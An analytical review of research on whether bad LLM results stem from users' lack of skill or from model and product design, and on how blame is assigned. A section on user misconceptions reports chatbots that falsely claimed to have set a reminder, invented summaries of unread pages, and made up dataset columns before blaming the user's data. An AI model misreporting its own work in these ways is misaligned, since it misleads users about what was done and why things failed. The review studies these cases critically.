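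Google built and tested these agents itself, and the researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. They scored the agent's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it. The Oxford participants lost at least as many correct answers after the conversation as during it, and an interview might not prevent those later losses. The Google study also had no group using a search engine, so it can't show whether people were better off with the agents than without them.

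A chatbot's questions help only if users notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google chatbot that asks for missing details. In one round of testing, it put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One person took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then moved the chatbot's answers to a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation, and people began to reply. Someone who had read the earlier transcripts without seeing the screen might have blamed the users for ignoring reasonable questions.

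In the final round, 130 people tried both this chatbot and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, on their own health questions. Gemini asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. People rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use in future. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and they cite earlier work in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance.

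None of these studies compares members of the public using a 2026 model with people using a search engine. A registered Chinese trial makes this comparison with a different model. According to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, it randomly assigns people to DeepSeek or a search engine and also compares them with DeepSeek alone and with doctors.

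### Doctors with access to an LLM

Evidence from 2024 suggests that doctors do not get much more from an LLM than the public does, so a lack of medical knowledge is probably not the only obstacle. In the trial that Lin describes, doctors who could consult GPT-4 outperformed doctors who could not, but by only about an eighth of the margin that GPT-4 achieved alone.

Bean and colleagues cite two similar results. In one study, doctors with an LLM were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone. In the other, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and the system alone did better than the radiologists in either case.

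Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they probably didn't fail for the same reason as the person who didn't say where the stomach pain was. More likely, they had trouble deciding when to accept a suggestion that conflicted with their own view. Doctors have to reject some of the model's suggestions, because some are wrong. Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already taken the history and selected the facts. Still, medical training did not make these doctors good at using the tool. The later trial that Lin describes helped doctors more by changing the workflow.

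### Software developers who thought they were faster

Programmers are experts who use LLMs heavily and can usually test whether the output works. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

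The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The measured times came from the developers' own records for each task, so their general impression contradicted what they had written down. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

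This is good evidence of overestimation among people who were not novices. It is less clear whether better AI skills would have removed the slowdown. Almost all the developers had used tools like ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training and checked that they could prompt Cursor effectively. The slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and they did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons within such a small group are weak evidence, and list better prompting among the things that might have produced a speedup.

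The developers' knowledge of their projects may help explain the slowdown. The AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. Someone new to a project has less knowledge for the AI to match. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI at work generally found larger benefits for less experienced workers. If those findings hold, inexperienced people can gain more from an LLM than experts do, even if they use it less well.

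METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI now seemed to reduce the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is conclusive on its own.

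METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Recording time had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

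The 19% slowdown should therefore not be quoted as a current fact about AI coding tools. The cause of the slowdown is also unclear. By the second trial, the returning developers had newer tools and several more months of practice, and METR did not vary the two separately, so better models, better users or both could explain the change.

### Does training users improve results?

If people get bad results from an LLM because they lack skill, teaching them to use it should improve those results. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) scored about a hundred learners on how well they wrote prompts and the quality of the resulting conversations. Each learner completed three sessions before training and three after. Both scores rose by what researchers would usually call a moderate amount.

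The learners followed one of three sets of prompting guidelines, and which set they followed made no difference. The benefit may have come from advice that all three sets shared, or from practice, since the study compared the same people before and after. Practice alone can also mislead people about when a chatbot saves time, as it did in the study by Yu and colleagues.

Researchers can separate the effect of training from the effect of practice by giving a comparison group an equally long lesson on something else. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) did this by randomly assigning 55 people to a 45-minute lesson on either writing prompts for programming or understanding code. It tested everyone on programming with prompts before and after the lesson. The two groups started with nearly equal scores, 3.71 and 3.63. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably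 detect only a fairly large effect. Programming exercises also differ from a medical worry in that the user can run the code to see whether it works.

For medical questions, a short lesson might teach people to say when a symptom started, where it is and how bad it is. That would address the incomplete messages in the Oxford trial, though the interviewing agents in the study by Breda and colleagues addressed the same problem by asking questions. Choosing between a model's right and wrong suggestions is harder to teach because it depends mostly on medical knowledge. Even the doctors in the 2024 trials, who had that knowledge, gained little.

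## Records of real conversations: what skilled and unskilled users do differently

Researchers choose the tasks in most randomised trials, but stored conversations show what people ask for when they choose for themselves and how they respond to wrong answers. The largest public collection is WildChat, which began in April 2023. Anonymous users got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for letting their conversations be published with identifying details removed.

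### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof had newer models label the conversations, because many concerned long programs or specialised subjects that a human reader would have to research. The models labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. In 12%, the failure was visible, for example because the user complained or corrected the model, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

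Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. In a "confidence trap", the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Someone might ask when a tax return is due, get the wrong date and say thank you. In a "silent mismatch", the model competently answers a question the user didn't ask. A woman who wants her speech shortened might get a well-written new speech instead. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying without having met their goal. Rarer types include loops, in which the model repeats the same answer despite corrections.

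Users may have noticed many of these "invisible" failures. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the record contains no reaction to the answer. A person who spots an invented book title, closes the window and searches elsewhere leaves the same record as a person who believes the title exists. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

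To find out whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% for the newest models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the method almost guarantees this, because no user read the new answers. Opus 4.6 also did the final labelling, so it graded some of its own answers.

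In the more detailed labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without clarifying the request in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original models. However, the share of answers that gave users more than they had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

### Skilled users had more failures

A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), examines how failures vary with the user's skill. It sampled about 1,000 English-language conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, 26,958 in total. The oldest model in the sample was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the newest was GPT-4.1-mini.

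Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's AI fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. It looked for 17 behaviours that suggest skill, such as refining a request over several messages, and seven that suggest a lack of it, such as passively accepting the answer. It also rated the task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Three other models then tagged signs of trouble in the conversation, and one of them, Opus 4.6, used the tags to classify whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible.

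Potts and Sudhof excluded two unusual groups of conversations from their main analysis, leaving 20,969. In these, the most skilled users brought much harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1 compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. The most skilled users worked with the model to improve the result in 93% of their conversations. The least skilled did this in under 1% of theirs, and tended to hand over the task and accept the reply.

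The most skilled users also had a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations (0.64 × 0.221) and 21% of the least skilled users' conversations (0.24 × 0.856).

| Share of all conversations | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
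|---|---|---|
| No failure detected | 76% | 36% |
| Visible failure | 3% | 38% |
| Mixed failure | 1% | 12% |
| Invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

Skilled users therefore had fewer invisible failures even though they attempted harder tasks. But this advantage depends on how we count mixed failures, which presumably include something the user let pass. If we add them to the invisible failures, the most skilled users have more, at 26% compared with 21%.

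### How skill can go with both more failures and more success

Harder tasks produce more failures whoever attempts them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in January 2026 that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. To separate skill from difficulty, Potts and Sudhof fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. They counted a conversation as a success if the labels showed no sign of failure. Leaving out an adjustment for the subject and one term that was close to zero, their formula for the log-odds of success is

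2.087 + 0.111 × *fluency* − 0.236 × *turns* − 0.517 × *difficulty*,

where fluency runs from 1 (minimal) to 4 (high). Each step up in fluency multiplies the odds of success by about 1.12. Each extra turn multiplies them by 0.79, and each extra point of difficulty multiplies them by 0.60.

If two people attempt a task of difficulty 3 and both take two turns, the formula gives the least skilled user a 54% chance of success and the most skilled user 62%. If each instead attempts a task of their group's average difficulty, with the least skilled user taking one turn and the most skilled user taking six, their chances become 77% and 38%, close to the actual success rates of 76% and 36%. Skill helps just as much in the second calculation, but the most skilled user's harder task and longer conversation outweigh it.

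The effect of skill is statistically significant but small. One extra point of difficulty lowers the odds of success by more than moving from the lowest to the highest fluency raises them.

It is also debatable whether the formula should hold conversation length fixed, because length is partly a result of both skill and failure. Skilled users have longer conversations because they keep refining the result, and failures make conversations longer because the user has something to correct. Comparing only conversations of equal length can therefore hide part of skill's effect or exaggerate it.

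### Do the labels measure the user's skill?

Claude judged each user's skill from the same conversation that supplied the outcome, so the same person could be rated unskilled in one conversation and skilled in another. Suppose a woman asks for the capital of Australia on Monday, gets the right answer and leaves. On Tuesday she asks for help with a program, but the code doesn't work and she spends ten messages getting it fixed. The data could record a success by an unskilled user and a visible failure by a skilled one. Potts and Sudhof write about what happens "as users gain experience with AI", but they didn't follow anyone over time.

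The link between skill and visible failure is also partly built into the definitions, because pushing back both counts as a sign of skill and makes a failure visible. The link between skill and success doesn't have this problem. If anything, the scoring understates how often skilled users succeed, because a conversation counts as a failure even when the user catches a mistake and gets it corrected.

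The fluency label can be a poor measure of a user's skill. Potts and Sudhof left out one group of 4,335 conversations in which people used versions of a single prompt for generating Midjourney image instructions, which went viral in 2023. Claude rated 98% of these users as moderately fluent, but anyone can paste in a prompt that someone else wrote, so the rating reflected the quality of the text more than the user's ability.

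The failure labels have weaknesses too. In the earlier study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on whether and how visibly a conversation had failed 94% of the time when they worked from a summary of the tags, but only 86% when they read the conversation itself. Even when the two models agreed, both could have been wrong. The overall failure rate also fell from 63% in the earlier study to 33% in the later one, which used the same method. This may be partly because the later study included newer models and left out the viral prompt, which rarely gave people what they wanted.

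These labels probably miss a larger share of the novices' failures. A user's objection helps the labelling model spot a wrong answer, and without one the model has to find the mistake by itself. Some of the 76% of novice conversations with no detected failure may therefore have ended with a wrong answer that the user also missed.

Whether a failure is visible depends on the task as well as the user. In the earlier study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see that it doesn't work. The later study adjusted for subject area but didn't measure how much users knew about it. A doctor who objects to a wrong dose may be using medical knowledge that a course in prompting wouldn't teach.

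Potts and Sudhof work at the AI company Bigspin AI (Potts is also at Stanford University), and they recommend using their types of failure to monitor AI products. They have published their code and labels, so others can check the analysis. They conclude that users should question answers and refine their goals, and that developers should design products to encourage this. They also write, "When something fails, we blame the model." This is the second claim almost word for word, but they have no data on whom anyone blamed.

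The studies give reasonable evidence that conversations go differently when people push back, but they don't show that teaching novices to push back would improve their results. Testing that would take a trial that randomly assigns people to training.

### Experienced users of Claude

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 of people using newer Claude models. One, *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January, all with several exchanges. An automated system checked each conversation for 11 skilled behaviours. The framework behind the study lists 24, but the other 13, such as being honest with colleagues about using AI, happen outside the chat.

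In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on. People in these conversations showed an average of 2.67 other skilled behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest, and were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Longer conversations give people more time to show any behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that something else, such as task complexity, could explain the pattern.

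When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, people gave more direction and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Polished work may discourage checking, much as, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident. Anthropic also suggests that people may have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, which the chat record would not include.

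*The AI Fluency Index* doesn't measure whether people got what they wanted. Anthropic (2026) examined that in its Economic Index report on "learning curves", using a sample of a million conversations from February. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Within the same narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a particular company, the difference was about 3 points. After Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use, it was about 4. (The report's summary says experienced users have a "10% higher success rate", which seems to be a relative figure.)

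A user's sign-up date doesn't depend on how a particular conversation went, unlike the ratings in the WildChat study. But time since sign-up isn't a direct measure of skill, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded.

A more serious problem is that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose that half of new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, and nobody improves. New users will average 65%. If everyone in the less successful half gives up within six months, the remaining users will average 70%, so experienced users will have a 5-point advantage without having learned anything. Anthropic says that it can't observe people who stopped using Claude, and that early adopters may have been different from the start.

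The report therefore says only that the difference "could" be evidence of learning by doing. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, went further in Axios' *America's next class war* (2026), saying the analysis "shows you can develop skills" for getting more value from an LLM. People may well be able to develop such skills, but the analysis doesn't show that. Even if experience caused the whole difference of 4 or 5 points, inexperience wouldn't explain most failures.

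### When users expect functions the chatbot lacks

Using a chatbot well includes knowing what it can't do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python for requests the chatbot had no way to carry out. That chatbot could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs, draw pictures or remember earlier conversations.

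LLMs picked out possible cases, and the researchers reviewed 754 of them by hand. In 450, the user appeared to expect a function that the chatbot lacked. Those 450 are about 4% of the conversations searched, and the true share is probably higher because the screening will have missed some cases.

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | With an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% |
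| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing an image, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

Fewer people expected the chatbot to remember an earlier session, to control their computer, to know the latest version of a programming library, or to reset itself when they typed "clear". O'Brien and colleagues call all of these *potential* misconceptions, because a record can't show what someone believed. A person who types "1+1" may just be testing the chatbot.

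The chatbot's replies often made the misunderstanding worse. The researchers found an explicit refusal in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. One person linked to a page of documentation, and the model, which hadn't read it, gave "key points" that described a different method. Another asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the model said it had set one. A third asked for the Earth's effective temperature, in what looked like a homework question. The correct figure was about 255 kelvin, but the model answered about 0.6, close to absolute zero, and the user went on to the next problem.

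The replies could also mislead the user about why a program failed. Someone asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave a link to the data. The model couldn't open the link, so it made up some of the column names. When the program crashed, the model told the user to make sure the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns. A novice who trusted this advice would have blamed their data, or themselves, for a crash caused by the model's guess.

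People seemed to learn from failures they could see. The researchers identified repeat users by their scrambled internet addresses, an imperfect method because people can share an address or have several. Users at 62 addresses asked for an image or other non-text output, and none of them did so in a second conversation. Users at 144 addresses expected the chatbot to read web pages, and those at 26 of them (18%) did so again. When a chatbot can't draw, the user can usually see that it failed, but it can easily write a plausible summary of a page it never opened. However, people who got a refusal may simply have stopped using WildChat.

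A lack of AI fluency only partly explains these mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI released a tool for running Python with GPT-4, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, so a request that was reasonable in one product could be impossible in another. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products list their missing functions outside the chat, because a model's descriptions of its own abilities are unreliable. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so users who expect these functions are right more often than they were in 2023.

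### OpenAI's "capability overhang" and Benedict Evans's reply

AI companies also argue that users are the limiting factor. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, describes a widening gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* describes OpenAI and Microsoft as arguing that users, not models, are now the bottleneck.

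OpenAI's main evidence comes from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who all pay for the same plan. It measured their use of "thinking capabilities" by counting the tokens that models generate while reasoning before they answer. A power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many of these tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median subscriber. Even among active users of the version for large businesses, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

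These figures show that people use ChatGPT very differently, but they don't show that typical users are missing out. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need as much computation as someone checking a financial model. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people with suitable work would be more likely to use those features, and participants in the study by Yu and colleagues expected a chatbot to save far more time than it did. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats more reasoning as higher productivity and would itself benefit most from increased use.

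OpenAI has since published similar comparisons between companies. *Introducing B2B Signals* reports that leading firms used 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms, up from twice as much in April 2025. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap. In *Enterprise signals*, which counts the tokens in models' output, the gap grew from 2.6 times in January 2026 to 8.3 times in June. OpenAI defines the leading firms as the top 10% by tokens per user, so they are bound to be ahead on that measure. The growth of the gap is more informative, but agents working on long tasks produce huge numbers of tokens, and OpenAI admits that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

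In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Benedict Evans writes that talk of a capability gap seems like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a need many people have. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, a better model may not help. They may be stuck in front of a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

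The usage figures don't support Evans's conclusion that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, because someone who sends two messages every day would also send fewer than 1,000 a year. Light use doesn't prove that a product is weak, either, since people may need it only occasionally. But the criticism does show that OpenAI's data don't identify the cause of the gap. The same gap would appear if users lacked skill, if the product were badly designed, or if most people had little use for its advanced features.

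OpenAI's executives also attribute the gap partly to products. Simo writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leading AI company will be the one that turns research into "undeniably useful" products. Breda and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots supports this approach, because changing how the chatbot asked questions improved its diagnoses without any user training.

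Among OpenAI's business customers, weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, then grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales after February 2026, probably from very small numbers. A change in the product also explains this growth more easily than a sudden improvement in users' skill. In its report on these figures, OpenAI writes that agents have "increasingly found product-market fit" with office workers since the start of the year.

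## Arguments and studies about whom people blame

When someone complains online that an LLM did a job badly, a common reply is "skill issue", video-game slang meaning that the player is bad and the game is fine. Nielsen points out in *That's a Skill Issue* that designers who study how people use products tend to blame their own design when a user is confused. This is a disagreement about who deserves the blame for bad results. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whom people blame in practice.

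### The case for blaming the user

*Hallucination as a User Error*, a July 2025 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, predicts that people will increasingly blame hallucinations on users, for choosing a bad model, writing a bad prompt or giving an LLM the wrong task. Its author had co-written a paper on LLMs that invent citations in economics, and a critic on X objected that the paper tested only GPT-4o, which the critic thought too weak to bother with.

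The post doesn't say whether this would be fair, but sometimes it would be, because the user often has information that the developer lacks. If someone asks a chatbot for a list of court cases, the developer can't tell whether it is for a novel or a legal brief, but a lawyer writing a brief knows and can decide how carefully to check the list. Lawyers should read the cases they cite anyway, whether a colleague, a search engine or an LLM found them. Searching for an invented case takes a minute or two, and by mid-2025 it had been public knowledge for two years that chatbots invent cases.

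Blame can also make people more careful. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people examine information more closely when they expect others to evaluate their judgment. A lawyer who can blame the AI for a made-up case without facing consequences has less reason to check the next one.

### The case for blaming the design

Nielsen kept apologising for misusing a programming tool called Web Origami. Its maker, Jan Miksovsky, wondered instead whether the tool failed to match what users expect. Nielsen prefers this attitude, and complains that telling people to learn the technology better creates a "priesthood" who know the right incantations. But after failing to get the results that others report with LLMs, Nielsen sometimes suspects that their claims are false and sometimes that Nielsen lacks the skill.

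The best-known defence of the designer's attitude is Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things*, first published in 1988. If people keep pushing a door that opens only when pulled, the handle is probably at fault. Norman argued that designers should expect errors and make them hard to commit, easy to notice and easy to undo. He also observed that people often blame themselves for their trouble with badly designed objects. If LLM users do the same, the technology gets too little blame.

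By Norman's standard, the chatbot in the study by O'Brien and colleagues had a design fault, because it often made up a summary of a page when people pasted in a link. It was easy to predict that people would paste links, and software can detect a link far more easily than a beginner can detect a made-up summary.

This argument covers only errors that a designer can predict. A door has one function, but people can ask an LLM for almost anything, so its designers won't predict every way of misusing it. Preventing an error can also remove something useful. A chatbot that refused to name any court case would never invent one, but it also couldn't help a lawyer find relevant cases.

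### Who could have prevented the error cheaply?

One way to decide between the two sides is to ask who could have foreseen the error and how hard it would have been for each to prevent it. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a similar test for accidents, in which whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply bears its cost.

Suppose 10,000 lawyers each get 100 citations a year from a research tool, and it takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists. Checking them all would take the lawyers about 33,000 hours a year. If the company can write software in 2,000 hours that looks up every citation before displaying it, the company can prevent invented cases with far less work. But the software can't tell whether a real case helps a particular client. The lawyer can find that out by reading the case, so a brief that misapplies a real case is mainly the lawyer's fault.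 If the company hasn't written the software, both are at fault for an invented case, because a lawyer who knows about the problem can still avoid it with a two-minute check.

The same test gives mixed results for the accusations in the blog post. A researcher can easily find out which model they are using. But people using ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 had no obvious way to know how old its model was, and OpenAI could easily have told them.

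Bad prompts are often a poor reason to blame a novice. Participants in the Oxford medical trial couldn't easily foresee which symptoms mattered. A chatbot can ask about them, as the chatbots in the trial by Breda and colleagues did, though this takes a few extra messages.

Users can more fairly be blamed for failing to check answers, although checking takes more time than it might seem. People are so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones that they can't save time by checking only the wrong ones. They can still decide what to check based on what is at stake, for example by looking up every drug dose but no film recommendations.

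Whether a user is to blame for choosing the wrong task depends partly on what the seller told them. A lawyer who bought a research tool advertised as "hallucination-free" had a better excuse than one who trusted a general chatbot's citations in 2025.

A professional who skips a quick check for a well-known error when a lot is at stake deserves the most blame. The case for blaming the user is weakest when a beginner asks about an unfamiliar subject using the product's default settings. The beginner's lack of skill may still have caused the failure, but that alone doesn't make the beginner blameworthy.

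### The moral crumple zone

People may blame a user who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

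One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made errors, but the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in an emergency.

Something similar could happen in an office. Suppose a bank uses an agent to draft 300 replies to customers a day and has a clerk approve each one, which leaves 96 seconds per reply in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a wrong reply goes out, the clerk will have approved it, but the bank chose the agent and set the pace. A company can also call a failure "user error", as Amazon did with outages that a press report linked to an AI coding tool. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the user had.

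Senior staff can be in the same position. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they didn't fully control, and 70% of respondents said the business was deploying technology faster than IT could track it. The executives were describing their own situation, and IBM sells tools for governing AI, so the figures may overstate the problem.

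Elish's cases show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) provides some experimental support for the idea. Participants judged hypothetical fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. This is evidence against the idea that people always blame the technology first, though the participants were judging strangers, and the experiment was about cars rather than LLMs.

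Elish's theory and the claim that people blame LLMs unfairly can both be true, because different people may be assigning the blame. A clerk might blame the agent for a bad reply while the bank blames the clerk.

### When managers review an "AI employee's" work

Some companies now call their AI agents employees and list them on organisation charts. Wiles and colleagues tested whether this changes how managers review an agent's work. In their preliminary draft of March 2026, they report that 1,261 managers in human resources and finance completed a first survey, and 23% of them said their organisation listed AI agents on such charts. Only 857 returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. The press often gives the experiment's size as 1,261, which is the number who completed the first survey.

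Each manager had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained planted errors. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups, so the results don't depend on how good any particular model was.

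Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's corrections that were justified. They also asked managers to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders. The table shows the averages for the "AI tool" group and how the "AI employee" description changed them.

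| | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Firms with AI on the chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability: the manager | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability: the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |
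| Accountability: the team | 21% | −2.5 points | 21% | +2.8 points |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It had effects only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts. These managers reviewed the AI employee's drafts about 16% less accurately and took less of the responsibility. Describing the author as a human employee did not have these effects, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain them.

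*Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the lower accuracy and the change in blame as if they applied to everyone. *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* (PYMNTS) does the same with the increase in requests for review.

Even within those firms, the study's evidence on blame is its weakest part. The differences in accountability between firms with and without AI on their charts are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such firms, only about 60 of them read each description. Besides the label, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some may have checked the tool's work more carefully because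 it was new.

Managers in firms with AI on the chart were often right to ask for another review, although Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that people who asked were "sort of passing the buck". The experiment paid managers for asking if they had found less than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had found most. These managers found only 37% of the errors even when they thought a tool had written the drafts. When they thought an AI employee had written them, they did a worse review but were about 17 percentage points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask for another. Many seem to have known that the drafts needed a second review.

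In the full sample, the managers assigned most of the responsibility to themselves and only 14% to the AI tool. This doesn't fit the idea that people readily blame the technology. However, the researchers asked who was accountable for the documents, not who was to blame for a particular mistake, and people may answer differently after something has gone wrong. In a separate interview, one manager said of an AI error that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". PYMNTS repeats a story about an office with an AI system called Kevin, where colleagues would say "Kevin made a mistake".

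In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. This would make it harder to blame Kevin. But if the owner can't change the agent, slow it down or switch it off, the rule would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

### What managers and workers say about accountability

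Surveys of companies show disagreement about who should answer for AI, but few cover blame for a specific failure. A survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, comes closer than most, according to Startups Magazine. Asked who is accountable when an AI agent fails, 20% of workers chose the end user, 18% chose the IT team, and the rest were divided among other answers. So most workers don't hold the user primarily responsible. But the question was about agents in general, so the answers can't show whether workers would excuse a careless user.

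Executives also disagree about who is accountable for AI strategy. Fortune (2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm Pearl Meyer in which 32% of corporate leaders said top executives as a group were accountable. Another 27% named individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top executives, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance or legal. Accountability for strategy differs from blame for a mistake, but a company that hasn't settled who is accountable may struggle to decide whom to blame.

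Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), published in October, is the first in the study's four years to compare the views of company leaders with those of entry- and mid-level employees. It covers 1,416 people at large US companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, reports that 62% of managers and more senior staff now use AI daily, up from 46% a year earlier, while the share who feel excited about it fell by eight points to 51%. Forty-four percent called themselves cautious and a quarter sceptical. Many of these managers evidently find AI both useful and worrying.

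Their work has also changed, putting more of them in the bank clerk's position. According to Lichtenberg, 72% said they now focus on managing what AI produces instead of producing things themselves. Prasanna Tambe, one of the study's leaders, thinks companies have focused too much on what agents can do and too little on what people can verify. Lichtenberg adds, citing an interview with Tambe, that organisations haven't settled who is accountable for the mistakes that aren't caught. This is an expert's judgment, and none of the study's headline findings measures blame.

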